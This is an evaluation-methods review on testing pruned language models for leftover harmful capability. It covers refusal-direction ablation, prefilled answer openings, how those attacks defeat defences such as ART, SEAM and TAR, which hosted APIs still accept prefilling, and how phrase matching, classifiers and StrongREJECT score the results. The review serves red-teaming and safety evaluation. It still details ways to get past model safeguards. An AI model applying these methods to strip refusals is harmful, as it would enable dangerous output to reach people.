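A low refusal rate is not enough, because a model that writes nonsense doesn't refuse either. The harmfulness score of the unpruned model after ablation shows whether it gives usable answers once it stops refusing. The table can't show how much that score rose, because the unedited models had a prefilled opening and the refusal-pruned ones did not. But Orgad and colleagues also report HEx-PHI scores without prefilling. On plain requests, the unedited models scored 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.09 (Qwen2.5-14B) and 0.10 (Qwen2.5-32B). After the denser refusal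 pruning, they scored 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66. These scores are high enough that a loss of harmful ability could show up as a large drop. If the unpruned model had reached only 0.15, even a complete loss could have lowered the score by no more than 0.15.

The Llama results show why the refusal rate and the harmfulness score should be read together. Sparser pruning left fewer refusals than denser pruning, but the harmfulness score was also lower. Dividing each harmfulness score by the share of requests the model didn't refuse gives about 0.88 for the denser version and 0.78 for the sparser one. The sparser pruning therefore seems to have made the answers worse, and a separate rating of their coherence was also slightly lower, at 0.63 against 0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sparser version had both fewer refusals and a higher harmfulness score. An evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would have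 picked the sparser version for both models.

### What refusal ablation damages

The denser pruning lowered trivia accuracy by 0.05 in both models, slightly more than pruning harmful-generation weights did. It also raised perplexity much more, to 8.0 in Llama and 6.7 in Qwen. The sparser variant barely changed either measure.

Removing a direction also appears to have little effect on most standard benchmark scores. Arditi and colleagues found that general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics scores stayed close to the originals, within 99% confidence intervals for all but two of the models. The exception was TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell consistently. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

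Damage near the boundary of refusal is clearer in the explanation scores. Orgad and colleagues asked models to explain why a request was harmful, without answering it. The explanations, rated by another language model, got worse after both kinds of refusal pruning, with scores falling from 5.0 to 2.4 in the worst case. The measurement may account for part of the fall, because the unedited models were given the opening of a good explanation and the pruned ones were not. It can't account for all of it, because some of the pruned models' explanations were plainly wrong. After the denser pruning, Qwen2.5-14B explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and objected to a cyberattack because of its cost. After the sparser pruning, models tended to answer the harmful request instead of explaining the harm.

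Refusal ablation evidently changes more than the decision to refuse, because the same models also became worse at recognising harm. With the denser pruning, Qwen2.5-14B labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, compared with 99% before. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite error, labelling 63% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The 99% and 2% figures again come from prefilled answers.

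Comparing the original and pruned models would largely cancel out this damage if it were the same in both, but two edits can do more damage together than either does alone. When Orgad and colleagues compared a range of pruning settings under the combined attack, they measured harmfulness after refusal ablation but measured trivia accuracy on the pruned model without ablation. Their accuracy figures therefore can't show whether a model that works after either edit alone fails after both. An evaluator needs to run the benign tests on the model with both edits, preferably including some tests that require long answers.

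### Would removing any direction have the same effect?

Refusal ablation edits every layer of a model, and any such edit could disturb the model's behaviour, whether or not it targets refusal. A fair test therefore compares the damage from ablating the refusal direction with the damage from ablating randomly chosen directions.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim ran this control in June 2026 in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, a study of how models describe their own answers. They prefilled the opening of some harmful answers, then asked the model whether it had meant to give each answer. They measured how many percentage points more often the model said yes for its natural answers than for its prefilled ones. They then removed either the refusal direction or one of ten random directions and measured this gap again.

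| Model | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing the refusal direction nearly closed the gap in every model, but part of this effect is not specific to that direction. The result alone therefore does not show that this kind of self-report depends on refusal. Removing a random direction closed more than half of the gap in three models and all of it in Qwen3-14B. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which removing random directions left the gap about as large as before.

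The gap between the two claim rates also doesn't show how the model changed. In Qwen3-14B, removing the refusal direction brought both rates to about 74%, while removing random directions raised the rate for prefilled answers to about 88%, close to the rate for natural answers.

General knowledge tests did not reveal any of this. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.1 points of the original for every model under both kinds of ablation. In Gemma-3-12B, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't find a clean refusal direction, and they concluded that their edit removed substantial benign behaviour along with refusal, but MMLU accuracy only changed from 71.2% to 71.3%. A better sign of the problem was the small rise in unsafe answers, which at 10.6 percentage points was the smallest among the seven models for which they report one.

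They measured self-reports, so the results don't show that random directions change refusal or harmfulness. But they do show that an apparently harmless edit can change a safety measurement, and such an edit might damage a pruned model more than the original. The random control in the pruning study doesn't test this, because it pruned random weights in place of the harmful-generation weights. The missing control would remove a random direction, or a random set of weights matched to the refusal weights, from both the original and the pruned model. If only the pruned model's benign answers got worse, its low harmfulness score under the combined attack would probably be partly due to fragility.

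### Does refusal have a compact internal form?

If refusal depended on one small part of a model, an evaluator could remove that part and be fairly confident that refusal was gone. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction was enough to stop refusal. Orgad and colleagues also conclude that refusal is compact, because pruning refusal weights in a few neighbouring layers worked about as well as pruning them throughout the model.

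In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon disabled each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and refusal of harmful requests didn't drop at all. Disabling a whole attention layer generally left refusal intact too. Disabling the first attention layer, or all of them, did stop the refusals, but only because the model then produced gibberish.

| What the researchers removed | Models | Effect on refusal |
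|---|---|---|
| One direction, from all activations | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Mostly gone |
| Weights tied to refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | Mostly gone |
| One attention head at a time | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unchanged |
| A whole attention layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unchanged, except where the text collapsed |

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Refusal could be spread across the model's components and still lie along a single direction in its activations, if many heads and layers each write a little along that direction. Disabling any one of them would then change almost nothing, while erasing the direction would block all their contributions.

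Kwon did look for a single direction, but by testing how well the model's activations predicted which harmful prompts it would refuse. The test used a mild prefilled opening, under which the model refused 41 harmful prompts and answered 29. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best single direction reached about 0.73, and a predictor that used all the activations reached about 0.85. Adding the direction associated with refusing didn't restore any refusals under a full-strength prefilled opening.

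This is evidence that no single direction fully determines whether the model refuses, but it comes from only 70 harmful prompts. Arditi's team removed a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which is a different contrast. Kwon's direction experiments also tried to restore refusal by adding a direction, and did not test whether projecting out the direction from Arditi's team would remove refusal. Refusal could depend on a direction even if adding that direction does little to restore refusal under attack.

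Model size probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Kwon worked mostly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, but the 13 chat models also included small ones. A check on a 14-billion-parameter model again found no single component whose removal selectively stopped refusal. However, the two studies had no model in common, and Kwon's results varied between models. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused only 63% of plain harmful requests, a single direction predicted refusals about as well as all the activations did. Kwon also didn't test individual neurons in the layers between attention steps, or sparse features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network learns to pick out.

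Other researchers also disagree about this. Young reviews work that found several refusal directions, including a study by Joad and colleagues in which geometrically distinct directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. So even if a model has several refusal directions, an evaluator may not need to remove them all. On the present evidence, single-direction ablation is a reasonable method to try first. Although it worked in 13 older models, evaluators still need to check it in each new one.

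### When refusal survives

The test becomes less informative the more often the model still refuses after ablation. Suppose a pruned model scores H on average after refusal ablation but still refuses a share r of the requests. Assume that each refusal scores 0, that answers score between 0 and 1, and that the model's other answers would stay the same if it stopped refusing. Its average score without refusal would then lie between H and H + r.

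A pruned model might score 0.08 while the unpruned model scores 0.69 under the same conditions. If the pruned model still refuses 10% of requests, its score without refusal could be at most 0.18, so it has clearly lost much of its ability to give harmful answers. If it still refuses 60%, its score without refusal could be as high as 0.68, so it may have lost almost none of that ability.

The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. Dividing H by 1 − r gives a lower estimate, 0.20 in the second case, but the requests that a model still refuses after ablation may be the most harmful.

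Young's November 2026 comparison shows that an ablation method that worked on an earlier model may not work on a newer one. Young ablated refusal in five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with the same search budget for each. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model refused. With methods that remove directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. With a method that instead optimises the edit to make activations on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

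Newer models were therefore not uniformly harder to ablate. One edit to Gemma-4-31B left more refusals than the unedited model had. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. In the Gemma pair, the apparent increase in difficulty for direction-based methods came from a set of malicious-code requests and reversed on the public test sets. Only the increase for direction-based methods in the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation expected between repeated runs. The optimisation results come from one run per model, and a larger search budget might have removed more refusal. These limits matter for ranking the models, but less for an evaluator, who only needs to know how much refusal remains in the model under test.

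Some developers deliberately train models to keep refusing after ablation. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, present a defence that makes activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that ablation would remove. They compared it with several others, including ART, a defence by Kuo, Yadav and Smith that trains a model to refuse even without such a direction. The following harmfulness scores are for Qwen2.5-7B:

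| Attack | No defence | INSEP | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Removing one direction with an offset | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Removing several directions | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Prefilling alone | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

An evaluator who removed one direction from the ART model would measure a fall from 0.80 to 0.16 and might conclude that the model had lost most of its harmful ability. The automated search produced a score of 0.60 from the same defended model, so the model still had most of that ability. Brugere's team retrained ART and used it alone, although its creators proposed it as an addition to another defence. The figures may therefore understate how well ART works as a defence, but the example still holds.

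INSEP is a harder case because its score stayed low under every attack. INSEP trains the model to preserve refusal and doesn't target its ability to write harmful answers. The defended model also kept its general knowledge and wrote coherent, direct answers, so its scores most likely stayed low because refusal survived. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that optimises a new direction against the defended model, which might remove more refusal.

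Harmfulness scores can also be low because a defence has left the model unable to answer most questions properly. On Gemma-2-2B, a defence called AMRA reduced harmfulness to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's responses answered the question asked.

A model pruned to remove harmful generation could resist refusal ablation even if no one trained it to, because pruning changes its activations and makes it refuse more. If many refusals remain after ablation, the evaluator can try a different kind of ablation, as the ART results suggest. If many still remain, the low score is inconclusive, and the evaluator should report it alongside the refusal rate.

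## Prefilling the answer, and why it is added to refusal ablation

In prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the answer, and the model has to continue from them. This leaves the model unedited, unlike refusal ablation. The two methods are used together mainly because each misses some refusals.

### How prefilling changes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request x and the tokens already written:

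P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Normally the model picks the first token itself, and for a harmful request an instruction-tuned model will usually pick the start of a refusal. With prefilling, the evaluator fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model picks only the tokens after them:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The effect is easier to see if the probability of a harmful answer with a particular opening is split in two:

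P(opening and harmful help | x) = P(opening | x) × P(harmful help | x, opening)

Suppose safety training has lowered the first factor to 0.001 but left the second at 0.8. Without prefilling, the model would give harmful help in fewer than one in a thousand tries. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1, so the rate rises to 80%. If pruning had also cut the second factor to 0.05, the rate with prefilling would be only 5%, which would reveal the loss.

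Prefilling does not change the model's weights, so any help in the continuation comes from what the model could already do and from information in the opening. Evaluators should therefore score only the continuation. Even that score does not measure ability alone, because a model can still refuse after the opening.

### Tests on 50 open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Their main test set has 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared five versions of each kind of opening, 115 in total. Two automatic judges rated the answers from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as a success only if both gave it at least 0.8.

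Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the five versions of the most effective kind of opening for a model worked. The any-strategy rate is the share for which at least one of all 115 openings worked. Because a model might give a harmful answer by chance in that many tries, they also sent each request 115 times without an opening. In this control, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so even a perfect any-strategy rate would be only 17 points higher.

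Prefilling worked on every model family. Among six large recent models, the best-strategy success rate was over 90% for four, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. An opening written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised its rate to 55%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

Success depended heavily on the choice of opening and where it was placed. Averaged over the six models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests, while a generic expression of agreement succeeded on only 20%. GPT-OSS-120B writes out its reasoning before its final answer. Its any-strategy rate was 25% when Struppek and colleagues fixed the start of the reasoning, and at least 99% when they skipped the reasoning and fixed the start of the final answer. A low score under one opening is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

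An opening can also make answers worse. Struppek and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Qwen3-Next. The Qwen models lost little accuracy in mathematics unless the opening disrupted the text, for example by reversing it. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems without an opening, but almost every kind of opening that skipped its reasoning lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening that kept the reasoning stage lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

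An evaluator who prefilled a pruned reasoning model in the first way could mistake this damage for an effect of pruning. Giving the unpruned model the same openings partly guards against this. The evaluator should also prefill answers to benign requests in both models, to check whether the pruned one is worse at continuing from an imposed opening.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with refusal ablation on the same three models, and neither method produced the better answers on all of them. For each request, another language model judged which method's highest-rated harmful answer was clearer, more complete and more detailed. It chose the prefilled answer for 87% of requests with GPT-OSS-120B, but the ablated model's answer for 86% and 92% with the two Qwen models. The Qwen results are more striking because the ablated side had only five answers per request to choose from,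 while the prefilled side had up to 115.

### Hosted services that still accept a prefilled answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can prefill its answers. Users of a hosted model can do this only if the provider supports it. In November 2026, DeepSeek's Chat Completions API still offered prefilling as a beta feature. Huawei Cloud offered it for some hosted models, according to documentation updated in August 2026, and SiliconFlow documents it for the open-weight models it hosts.

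Anthropic's newer models no longer accept prefilling. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, a software company's changelog entry from April 2026, states that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A user's forum post from June, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the error message. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* still lists Anthropic among the providers that support prefilling, but doesn't distinguish between model versions.

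These restrictions affect tests of prefilling alone but not the combined attack, since refusal ablation already requires access to the weights. A prefilling test can also fail without an error message. When a model doesn't support prefilling, Agno's software now adds a user message after the supplied opening, so the request goes through but the model starts a new answer instead of continuing the old one. An evaluator who uses a hosted model should check that the output continues from the opening.

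### Why a few words can override refusal

Kwon's July 2026 study, which found no single attention head responsible for refusal, was mainly an attempt to explain prefilling. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling a short affirmative opening reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 1.00 to 0.03. Kwon also examined 50 of the prefilled answers to see whether the model was helping. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 were coherent and harmful. The effect was weaker in two larger models. The refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.24 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.00 to 0.15 in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

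One possible explanation is that the opening stops the model from representing the request as harmful. To test this, Kwon trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the harmful prompts that the model answered scored 0.975 on average, about the same as those it refused (0.966) and far above harmless ones (0.055).

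The signal could not have changed, because the model computes those activations before it processes the opening. The result is useful because it shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Kwon then tried to bring refusal back by adding the activation direction associated with harm while the model processed the answer:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal rate |
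|---|---|
| Whole answer | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the answer only | 9% |

The outcome is evidently decided early in the answer, although some of this effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In a similar run, adding the harm direction raised refusal to 48%, while random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average.

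The "first half" also includes the prefilled words. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated itself, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. The intervention therefore works mainly by changing how the model processes the prefilled words.

Kwon also tested whether the model keeps relying on the opening as it writes. Kwon blocked attention to the opening while the model wrote the early part of its answer, so the model could not draw on the opening directly. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The experiment included base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no safety training.

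| Model | Harmful content, attention intact | Attention to the opening blocked | Attention elsewhere blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening in much the same way as the instruction-tuned one. Prefilling therefore seems to work mostly because language models continue a text in the way it began, which they learn to do before any safety training. Safety training adds refusal as a fallback. Blocking attention to the opening raised refusals in the instruction-tuned model from 3% to 24%. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did not clearly show the same rise, so the explanation of how refusal returns is less certain than the explanation of why the opening works.

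If pruning leaves the model's ability to write ordinary text intact, the model should still tend to continue from a prefilled opening. But that tendency competes with refusal, and pruning can make refusal stronger.

### Why prefilling alone is not enough

Pruned models still return to refusing after a prefilled opening. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning raised the refusal rate under prefilling from 35% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B, at settings that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 0.05. A low harmfulness score under prefilling, like a low score on plain requests, could therefore mean either that the model has lost the ability to produce harmful text or that it only refuses more.

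These rates are probably too high, because the keyword search also counted warnings that a request is illegal or unethical as refusals. For example, it counted 87% of the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B's answers as refusals. If all of those had been true refusals scoring zero, the model's average harmfulness could not have exceeded 0.13. It was 0.17, so some of them must have given harmful help.

Refusal ablation prevents many of the refusals that still occur with prefilling. The scores below are for unpruned, instruction-tuned models. The three OLMo rows are successive training stages of one model.

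| Unpruned model | Counted as refusals under prefilling | Harmfulness, prefilling | Harmfulness, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference optimisation | 79% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
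| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 87% | 0.45 | 0.62 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the combined attack almost quadruples the unpruned model's score, which leaves almost four times as much room for pruning to lower it. The increase is smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which already gave many harmful answers under prefilling alone. The scores of Mistral-7B and the first OLMo stage don't increase. In general, adding ablation raised scores most for the models that refused most under prefilling alone.

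A wider range makes a partial loss easier to detect. Suppose pruning halved Qwen2.5-14B's harmful ability. Its score would fall from 0.17 to about 0.085 under prefilling, or from 0.64 to 0.32 under the combined attack. Orgad and colleagues measured these baselines on a validation set of 100 requests. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average m over 100 requests is at most

√(m(1 − m)/100)

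If we treat the two models' scores as independent and use these upper limits, the drop is about 1.8 standard errors under prefilling and about 4.8 under the combined attack. Chance could plausibly produce the first drop but is very unlikely to produce the second.

### What prefilling adds to ablation

These figures support adding ablation to prefilling, but they don't show that prefilling improves on ablation alone. With refusal ablation alone, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.78 and Qwen2.5-14B 0.64, almost exactly their scores under the combined attack. On the separate HEx-PHI requests, Llama scored 0.69 with ablation alone and 0.67 with both.

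The prefilled opening could have raised both scores, since ablation left some refusals in both models. If it had turned all of them into answers as harmful as the rest, the scores would have risen to about 0.88 and 0.79. Either the models still refused many of these requests, or the opening lowered the scores of some other answers. Refusal rates under the combined attack would help settle this, but Orgad and colleagues don't report them.

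The better reason to add prefilling is that ablation may leave more refusals in the pruned model than in the unpruned one. A prefilled opening can get past some of them because it supplies the start of the answer, where refusals usually begin. For the unpruned models Orgad and colleagues tested, adding prefilling had almost no downside.

### When the combination is weaker

An evaluator still can't assume that combining prefilling with refusal ablation is always the strongest test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared plain requests, prefilling, refusal ablation and the combination on models protected by SEAM and TAR, two defences meant to stop people from training harmful behaviour into open-weight models. SEAM makes such training damage the model's general abilities, while TAR trains the model to stay safe after simulated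 attacks.

A classifier gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was harmful. These are the percentages of successful attacks on Llama models:

| Model and defence | Test set | Plain | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | AdvBench | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| 8B, SEAM | AdvBench | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| 8B, SEAM | HarmBench | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| 8B, SEAM | BeaverTails | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
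| 3B, none | BeaverTails | 16 | 37 | 59 | 89 |
| 3B, SEAM | BeaverTails | 3 | 20 | 41 | 80 |

In the 3-billion-parameter models, where ablation alone often failed, adding an opening raised the success rate by 30 to 39 points. In the 8-billion-parameter models, ablation alone left less room for improvement, and adding an opening to the SEAM model lowered the rate on two of the three test sets.

Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request, which may explain the lower rates. Once ablation has removed most refusals, the opening can prevent few more, and if it doesn't fit the request, it can still lead the model into a worse answer. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the result on a 3-billion-parameter model protected by TAR, where ablation alone succeeded on only 22% of requests and adding the opening lowered this to 13%.

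### How best-of-96 scoring inflates a rate

The high ablation rates also depend on how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. They tried 96 versions of the ablation on each 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. If each version succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁹⁶

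With p = 0.04, this is about 98%. That is close to the result for SEAM on AdvBench, where a randomly chosen version succeeded on 4% of requests and the best of 96 versions succeeded on 96%.

Real attempts are not independent, and some versions are much better than others. When Kuo and colleagues picked one version by its performance on separate validation requests, it succeeded on 84% of the AdvBench requests, so the SEAM model did keep a lot of harmful ability. But picking a single version can also fail badly, as it did on HarmBench, where the chosen version succeeded on only 8% of requests while at least one of the top five succeeded on 90%.

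Best-of-96 scoring also increases the effect of the classifier's false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 96 harmless answers about 62% of the time. A model that cannot produce harmful text could then appear to produce it for most requests.

The rate is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker could get, if the attacker can recognise a good answer, but it is a poor measure of how much ability one edited model has. To measure that ability, the evaluator should choose one ablation using separate requests and keep it fixed for the test.

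This affects how to read the fall from 96% to 88%. Kuo and colleagues don't state whether the 88% for both attacks together is also the best of 96 versions. If it is, adding the opening weakened the attack. If it comes from one version, the fairer comparison is with the 84% from the single validated version, and the opening may have helped slightly. The result is enough to question whether two attacks are always stronger than one, but not to estimate how much an opening weakens an attack.

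The TAR results for the 8-billion-parameter model need more caution, because the paper gives conflicting success rates for ablation alone. The rate on AdvBench is 62% in one place and 68% in another, and on HarmBench it is 33% and 77%, although both sets of figures are supposed to come from the same best-of-96 search. The corresponding figures for SEAM agree. With both attacks, the TAR model's rate on AdvBench was 43%, lower than either figure for ablation alone. On HarmBench it was 38%, which is either a small rise or a very large fall, so the HarmBench comparison is unusable until Kuo and colleagues resolve the discrepancy.

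An evaluator can avoid relying on the combined attack alone by running all four conditions on both the original and the pruned model, with the same openings for each. The evaluator should average the scores within each condition, then take the highest average for each model. Picking the best answer to each request across conditions would inflate the scores, as best-of-96 scoring does, though less. If the pruned model scores low under the combined attack but much higher under ablation alone, the higher score is the better estimate of what it can still do.

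## Scoring the answers: refusal, degenerate text or usable help

Two graders can score the same answers so differently that they rank the models in opposite orders. Suppose a pruned model responds to a harmful request by repeating one letter until it reaches the length limit. A grader that only looks for refusals would count this as a successful attack, even though the answer is useless.

### How four kinds of scorer treat the same answer

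Researchers mostly use four kinds of scorer. Phrase matching searches an answer for expressions such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. A harm classifier is a model trained to give a yes-or-no verdict on either whether a text contains harmful content or whether it fulfils a particular harmful request. StrongREJECT scores an answer from 0 to 1 for specific, relevant help. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers using written instructions.

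| Scorer | Refusal | Loop of repeated text | Vague answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Refusal, if the wording is on the list | Successful attack | Successful attack | Successful attack, unless it includes a listed warning |
| Harm classifier | Usually harmless | Usually harmless, unless the loop repeats harmful words | Either verdict | Harmful |
| StrongREJECT | 0 or close to it | Close to 0 | Should be low, but can be high | High |
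| Model judge | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Low, if the judge rates usefulness | High |

A vague answer here means fluent text on the right topic with no details that anyone could use.

An evaluator needs to count at least refusals, degenerate output and usable help separately, because a yes-or-no measure merges two of them. Phrase matching groups degenerate output with usable help, while a harm classifier groups degenerate output with refusals. Vague answers should also have their own count, since they suggest that the model can still write on the topic but has lost the substance.

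### A tally in which two scorers disagree

Suppose two pruned models each answer 100 harmful requests under the combined attack, and a careful reader sorts the answers. Assume that StrongREJECT scores a usable answer 0.8, a vague one 0.2 and everything else 0, and that phrase matching detects every refusal.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 40 |
| Degenerate answers | 75 | 5 |
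| Vague answers | 5 | 10 |
| Usable answers | 10 | 45 |
| Successful attacks by phrase matching | 90% | 60% |
| Average StrongREJECT score | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Phrase matching makes C look much more harmful than D, while StrongREJECT makes D look about four times as harmful as C. StrongREJECT is closer to the truth, since D gave usable help 45 times and C only 10.

The counts are needed alongside the StrongREJECT average to see why C scored so low. For C, the refusal rate r is 0.10, the degenerate share d of the remaining answers is 75/90, or 0.83, and the mean score u of the rest is 9/15, or 0.60. For D, these values are 0.40, 0.08 and 0.69. C's low score therefore comes mainly from broken text. D still refuses 40 requests, and if all those refusals became usable answers, its score would rise from 0.38 to 0.70. D's current score is therefore weak evidence about whether it has lost ability.

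The order of the checks matters because some answers fit two categories. In his study of refusal ablation, Young first set aside degenerate answers, then refusals, and counted the rest as compliance. Orgad and colleagues print one answer from a pruned Llama model that keeps repeating a garbled sentence about not providing information. Under Young's order, it would count as degenerate, but if refusals were checked first, it could count as a refusal. Young's order seems better for this test, since a model stuck in a loop has also failed to write a proper refusal. However, his automatic check for degenerate text catches only empty, repetitive or largely unprintable answers, so an evaluator would need another check for answers that are off-topic, or incoherent but not repetitive.

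### Phrase matching after a model has been edited

Orgad and colleagues ran into these problems when they tested many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Earlier researchers had measured the attack with phrase matching and with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Orgad and colleagues read the outputs and found that neither method reliably separated the pruned models from the unpruned ones. Phrase matching counted the pruned models' degenerate and off-topic text as successful attacks, so Orgad's team based its conclusions on StrongREJECT.

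Unpruned models can also give off-topic answers. In another test, Orgad and colleagues added an optimised string of text to each request. The unpruned Qwen models then complied, but wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. StrongREJECT gave these answers average scores of 0.049 and 0.026, while phrase matching would have counted them as successes.

Phrase matching also becomes less reliable after refusal ablation alone. Young compared it with WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for ten unedited models and 0.40 for 32 ablated ones. The share of answers on which the two methods disagreed rose from about 8% to 28%.

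Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the answer the phrase search covers. In the ablated models, phrase matching found 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard when it covered full answers, but the difference was only 0.5 points when it covered the first 100 tokens. Ablated models often comply and then add a warning, which a search of the full text counts as a refusal. Searching only the beginning avoids many of these errors but misses answers that comply at first and refuse later, which is common after a prefilled opening.

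WildGuard's labels can also be wrong, and Young had no human labels for the ablated models' answers to check them against. He cites earlier work in which kappa against human labels was 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models trained as judges. That ranking may not hold for the broken text that pruned models produce.

### Text copied from the prompt

The content classifier, Llama Guard 3, had a different weakness in the many-shot test. It checks whether an answer contains harmful content. A damaged model might copy harmful text from the hundreds of examples in its prompt, and the classifier could flag that text even if it had nothing to do with the request. Orgad and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust the measure, but they don't count how often it happened.

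Copying the prompt can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on encoded prompts, such as text with letters replaced by similar-looking characters. Their refusal judge counted an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the encoded text. They therefore recalculated each result without the copied answers and withheld results that changed too much.

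The combined attack supplies an opening that a pruned model might repeat, though it doesn't use encoded text or hundreds of examples. An evaluator should mark copied text before applying any other scorer, because a content classifier may label it harmful and a refusal judge may label it a refusal.

### Answers with the form of help but not the substance

StrongREJECT handles loops and off-topic text well, but it can score fluent answers too highly when they merely look right. Orgad and colleagues noticed this after training pruned models on a few harmful examples and then testing them with and without a prefilled opening. Some answers had a title, numbered steps and the right vocabulary but contained nothing usable.

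For example, one request was for a tool that generates fake business reviews. The unpruned model wrote a detailed specification, which scored 0.95. The pruned model named the tool and described it in one sentence, but its answer still scored 0.81. Another request was for a poem praising a genocide. The unpruned model complied and scored 0.36, while the pruned model condemned the genocide and scored 0.47.

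Across the five pairs of answers that Orgad and colleagues print, the average StrongREJECT score is 0.73 for the unpruned model and 0.66 for the pruned one. They chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the pairs don't show how common it is. If StrongREJECT overrates a pruned model's answers more than the original's, it understates the loss of ability and could hide a real loss, but it would not create a false finding of one.

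### Grading only what the model added

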